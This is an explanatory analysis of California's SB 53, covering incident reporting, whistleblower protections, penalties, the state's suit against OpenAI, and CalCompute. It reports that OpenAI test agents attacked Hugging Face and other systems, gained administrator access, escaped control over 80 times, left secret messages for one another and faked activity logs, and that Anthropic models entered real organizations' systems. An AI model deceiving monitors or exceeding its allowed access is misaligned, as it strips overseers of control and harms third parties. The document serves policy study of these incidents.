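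One condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was uncertain whether they had, because the agents might just have used every available means to finish the task, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence became stronger in late August, when METR published its investigation. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers use such logs to see what a model has done, so faking them looks like a deceptive technique aimed at monitoring.

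The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than the one in Mission Local's summary, which describes the law as covering incidents outside of an evaluation and so would excuse everything that goes wrong during testing. OpenAI's test measured skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena know of nothing to suggest that its designers planned for an attack on a real company.

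The hardest element to satisfy is that the behavior "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in AI capability raise the potential consequences of a model's actions, and that a break-in with limited losses is far less severe than mass injury or billion-dollar damage. John Lindsay of OpenAI gave another reason for doubt at the hearing. He said that three unusual conditions had coincided: an improvised communication channel between test runs, an unusually persistent internal model, and reduced safeguards. These conditions, he said, did not represent normal deployment.

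However, the Act requires evidence of increased risk here, not harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. The definition also covers risk from a model's development, so the attack isn't excluded because it happened in a test. The Act gives no baseline for "increased", so either side can be argued. Given the faked logs, the case for a duty to report seems at least as strong as the case against it, and section 5(b)'s call for a liberal reading adds some support.

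The state takes the opposite view. Snow testified that the OpenAI incident did not meet the threshold and that the summer's incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure, "not a reporting obligation under existing legislation". Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as she understood them, including 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. Neither discussed deception, and the hearing preceded METR's findings. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the definition. Lindsay said OpenAI could not definitively classify the incident under the law until its investigation was complete.

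Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, told the same hearing that a review of about 141,000 test logs had found three cases where its models got into the systems of real organizations. A test environment had internet access by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of it, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. On that account, the models did not deceive Anthropic, and there was no critical safety incident to report. Guru added that one of the models was not a frontier model. If it also falls outside the Act's definition of one, the Act would have encouraged but not required a report about it, even if the incident had been critical.

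Even if the Act had required a report from OpenAI, OES would have been entitled to only the four brief items. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce. But a company that discloses voluntarily also sets the terms. OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to assess the agents' behavior. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let them review only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Broadening the definition of an incident would not remove such limits unless OES also gained the power to investigate.

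New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically to California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the Hugging Face attack raises the same doubts there. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline makes no difference if a developer concludes that the event doesn't qualify.

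### Proposals to change the reporting duty

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that critics had wrongly dismissed his warnings as science fiction. He believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it had several triggers. Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, replied that this overlooked SB 53, which Newsom had signed and which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the yearly review of the Act's definitions doesn't extend to critical safety incidents.

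OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked for changes to the law on 21 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

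The Act already covers internal models to some extent, since incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model partway through training, which may not yet have used the 10^26 operations that would make it a frontier model. OpenAI's definition would closely fit the Hugging Face attack, but it would not cover a theft of model weights that injured no one, or deception confined to the developer's own network.

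OpenAI's motive for the request may be partly commercial. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert's view that the request could create an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards have come at "great cost", and smaller rivals may find such costs harder to absorb. That is a reason to examine what any new requirement would cost smaller developers, but the gap in the reporting duty exists whatever OpenAI's motives are.

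Arnold and Llerena propose a broader change that would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. Their main argument is that the present definition requires a developer to establish that a model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has increased before it must report, when the purpose of a report is to help find that out. To limit the burden, they would allow more time to report events that need no emergency response and let agencies adjust the rules as they learn which reports are useful. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

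As of early December 2026, the Legislature does not appear to have amended the reporting duty. At an oversight hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the Legislature reconvened, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026). Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop recommendations on AI safety. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign or veto those bills.

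## Whistleblower protections, penalties and CalCompute

Section 4 of SB 53 adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. These sections protect certain frontier developer employees who report dangers or breaches of the Act. Employees may know things that a company's filings leave out, such as the fact that nobody carried out a risk assessment.

### Who can report, and to whom

The chapter defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but gives no job titles. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad reading that includes anyone responsible for information security, and a narrow one limited to a company's safety team or even part of it. The institute thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

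The Labor Code's wider definition of a critical safety incident supports the broad reading. It applies to all foundation models, not just frontier models, and includes a theft of weights that causes only property loss. The employer must still be a frontier developer, but staff who guard its smaller models against theft have a good claim to be covered employees. The chapter doesn't define property, so it is unclear whether the copied weights themselves would count as a property loss.

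Section 1107.1(a) protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses either of two things:

- A catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
- The developer has violated the Act.

The employee may report the problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The developer may not retaliate against the employee or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure.

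These recipients do not include journalists or OES, even though companies send their incident reports to OES. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Section 1107.1 could protect a covered employee who reported that concern to the Attorney General, but not one who took it to a newspaper.

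Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review. The public can't obtain covered employees' reports through a records request. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must give the Legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information about these reports each year.

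### The September amendments

Earlier drafts protected contractors as well as employees, according to an earlier California Legislature analysis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. LawAI considers their exclusion a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and attack them to find weaknesses. A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee, but they would have to speak up without knowing whether the court would agree.

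The San Francisco Public Press examined the amendments in December 2025 and found that dozens of lines had changed between 2 and 5 September. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage. He said that more people might use the protections unfairly if too many qualified, and that AI companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. Senator Wiener said he could not recall the reasons for the late changes.

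Gandhi's concern is weaker because SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and people inside the company, not leaks to the press. Those officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets before passing a report on. Protecting contractors too would have increased the number of reports without making them public.

*More on SB 53*, a post on the Out of Control blog, argues that SB 53's whistleblower protections go too far, because California law already protected whistleblowers significantly and the additions have "serious side-effects".

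The San Francisco Public Press also reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, employees can raise a safety problem only after someone has been hurt. The statute doesn't support this. The definition of a critical safety incident helps determine which employees are covered, but section 1107.1(a) doesn't use it to limit what they may report. A danger can exist before any harm, so Wiener was right to tell the newspaper that the protection applies "before or after".

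Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, which is less than proof. But her objection has some merit, because the employee must still reasonably believe that the danger is on the scale of a catastrophic risk. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

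### Protection for other employees

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, still protects employees outside the safety team. It covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. Section 1107.1(j) confirms that this protection extends to reports of violations of the Act.

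| What the person reports | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of the Act | Protected by 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Protected by 1102.5 | Not protected by either |
| A catastrophic danger, with no breach of law | Protected by 1107.1 | Not protected by either | Not protected by either |

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to run a particular weapons test before every release. A marketing employee who learns that the company skipped the test can report this to the state under section 1102.5, since breaking the framework violates the Act. If the framework never promised the test, the same employee has no violation to report, however dangerous the model seems, though a covered employee could still report the danger. A vague framework therefore reduces what most employees can safely report.

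SB 53 also limits the agreements that AI companies can use to silence staff. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that departing employees would lose all their equity in the company unless they signed a promise not to criticize it. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't mention such arrangements. But section 1107.1 prohibits contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, so a company should not be able to use one to stop a report to the Attorney General. It could still try to restrain public criticism. The chapter also doesn't specify whether someone who has already left counts as an employee.

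### Notices and the anonymous channel

Every frontier developer must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can either keep a notice posted in every workplace, with equivalent notice to new hires and periodic notice to remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

Only large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A covered employee can use it if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, so the system has to allow replies to anonymous reporters. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

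This gives a board information that managers might otherwise keep from it. However, LawAI expects that companies could often work out who filed an anonymous report, particularly if only a small group has access to the channel, and nothing expressly forbids them from trying. A good-faith belief is enough to use the channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause for that belief. If a company identifies and fires an employee who sincerely reported a weakly supported suspicion, the employee may have no claim under section 1107.1.

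### Suing over retaliation

Section 1107.1(g) makes retaliation easier to prove by shifting the burden of proof. If a company fires a safety engineer six weeks after she writes to the Attorney General, she must first show that her letter was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it need not be the main reason. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A layoff list that named her before she wrote the letter might be enough, but a manager's recollection of poor work that nobody recorded at the time probably would not.

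An employee can also ask a court for an injunction during the case. The court must issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. In deciding on temporary relief, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

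A court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages and a proper time limit for suing, and predicts long disputes over what employees can recover. LawAI, by contrast, expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages. Section 1107.1(j) makes its remedies additional to those in other laws, which helps an employee who reported a violation and can also sue under section 1102.5. It is less certain what an employee who reported only a danger can recover.

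According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. The Act's larger penalty doesn't apply to retaliation because the whistleblower rules are in a different code.

### Civil penalties under the Act

Section 22757.15 lets the Attorney General seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer for four failures:

- It does not publish or send a compliant document that the Act requires.
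- It makes a false or misleading statement that section 22757.12(e) prohibits.
- It does not report a critical safety incident.
- It does not comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The September amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, so summaries that give the higher figure describe an earlier draft. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

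A company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in under half an hour. For the smaller company, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue, and the earlier maximum would have been 2%, which is still modest. If delaying a new model by a month would cost a company tens of millions of dollars, a single penalty gives it little financial reason to wait for a test that its framework requires.

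The total could be higher because the limit applies to each violation, but the Act doesn't explain how to count violations. A company that releases three models without a promised test has arguably committed three. It is less clear whether a company that leaves a defective framework on its website for a year has committed one violation or a new one each day. A court would have to decide, and the first such case will considerably affect how well the law deters violations.

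This penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, but there may be few of them. In January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and counted only OpenAI as large. The list was probably incomplete, because Anthropic had already announced its framework for complying with the Act.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. This is California's first major case over AI agents that escaped a developer's control. The complaint's caption cites two older laws, the state's unfair competition law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not the Act.

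The Act may still be relevant to the case. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, so the state can base a claim on a company's breach of another statute. The complaint alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and didn't comply with its own internal policies. Both allegations resemble failures subject to penalties under section 22757.15, though breaking the internal policies would violate the Act only if they are part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework.

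According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that agents also attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. It calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

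The remedies may help explain which laws California chose to sue under. Section 22757.15 provides only for a fine, whereas Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those the state considers risky. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state also wants OpenAI to return money that people and organizations lost and to pay $2,500 per violation. That is much less than the Act's $1 million, but if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation of consumer law, 400 customers would bring the total to $1 million.

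OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out. It also said that since the attack it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened the safeguards on its research systems, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which models act against its intentions. These steps may affect what a judge orders OpenAI to do next, but they don't address the allegation that its statements before July were misleading.

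The unfair competition law might also apply to smaller frontier developers. If one failed to publish a transparency report, the state could argue that this was an unlawful business practice and seek a court order or the lower penalties. The developer would answer that the Legislature deliberately exempted smaller companies from fines, but section 5(c) of SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which seems to favor the state.

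### CalCompute

Section 11546.8 of the Government Code, also part of SB 53, establishes a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster (a large group of connected processors that people can use remotely). The cluster must at least foster research that benefits the public and expand access to computing resources. University researchers, for example, might use it for experiments they couldn't otherwise afford. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes CalCompute's purpose as supporting AI research and safety testing, although the section doesn't mention testing.

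CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it and help people use it. The ownership requirement seems to rule out simply buying time from a commercial provider. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it.

The consortium has 14 unpaid members:

| Members | Number | Who appoints them |
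|---|---|---|
| Representatives of universities, other research institutions and national laboratories | 4 | Secretary of Government Operations |
| Experts in technology and AI | 4 | Secretary of Government Operations |
| Labor representatives | 3 | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest representatives | 3 | Senate Rules Committee |

The Secretary of Government Operations appoints eight of the consortium's 14 members. The Government Operations Agency must send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027. The report must cover California's existing computing infrastructure, the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, possible sources of money, how to govern the cluster and how to choose its users. The consortium dissolves when the agency submits the report. This process would produce only a proposal, and the state would still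 have to pay for the machines.

Under subdivision (k), section 11546.8 takes effect only when a budget act or another measure appropriates money for it. SB 53 itself appropriated none (the line below its digest reads "Appropriation: NO"), and it is unclear whether a later budget act did. Without an appropriation, there is no consortium and the January deadline has no legal effect. The deadline is fixed, so an appropriation near the end of 2026 would leave almost no time to write the report.

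### Limits on SB 53

Under section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, which would be true under the US Constitution even without this clause. According to the San Francisco Public Press, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatens to withhold broadband money from states that don't comply. The order doesn't repeal SB 53. To overturn the law in court, the federal government would need to show that it conflicts with the Constitution or valid federal law. If a court struck down one provision, section 5(a) would keep in force any others that can work without it.

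Under Section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. For example, if a defense contract prohibited a company from revealing that a certain model existed, the contract would override the duty to publish a transparency report on that model. A contract that merely made reporting inconvenient would not qualify, and the company's duties for its other models would continue. Since the developer and the federal agency write the contract, the exception still gives them some power to decide what the developer discloses under SB 53.

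The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, which also limits what employees can report. A covered employee who believes that an agency's lawful use of a model could kill hundreds of people can't rely on that danger alone. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the developer had violated the Act.

Section 5(f) overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, therefore can't require the company to pass a city safety test before releasing a model. It can still regulate other matters, such as its police department's use of AI.
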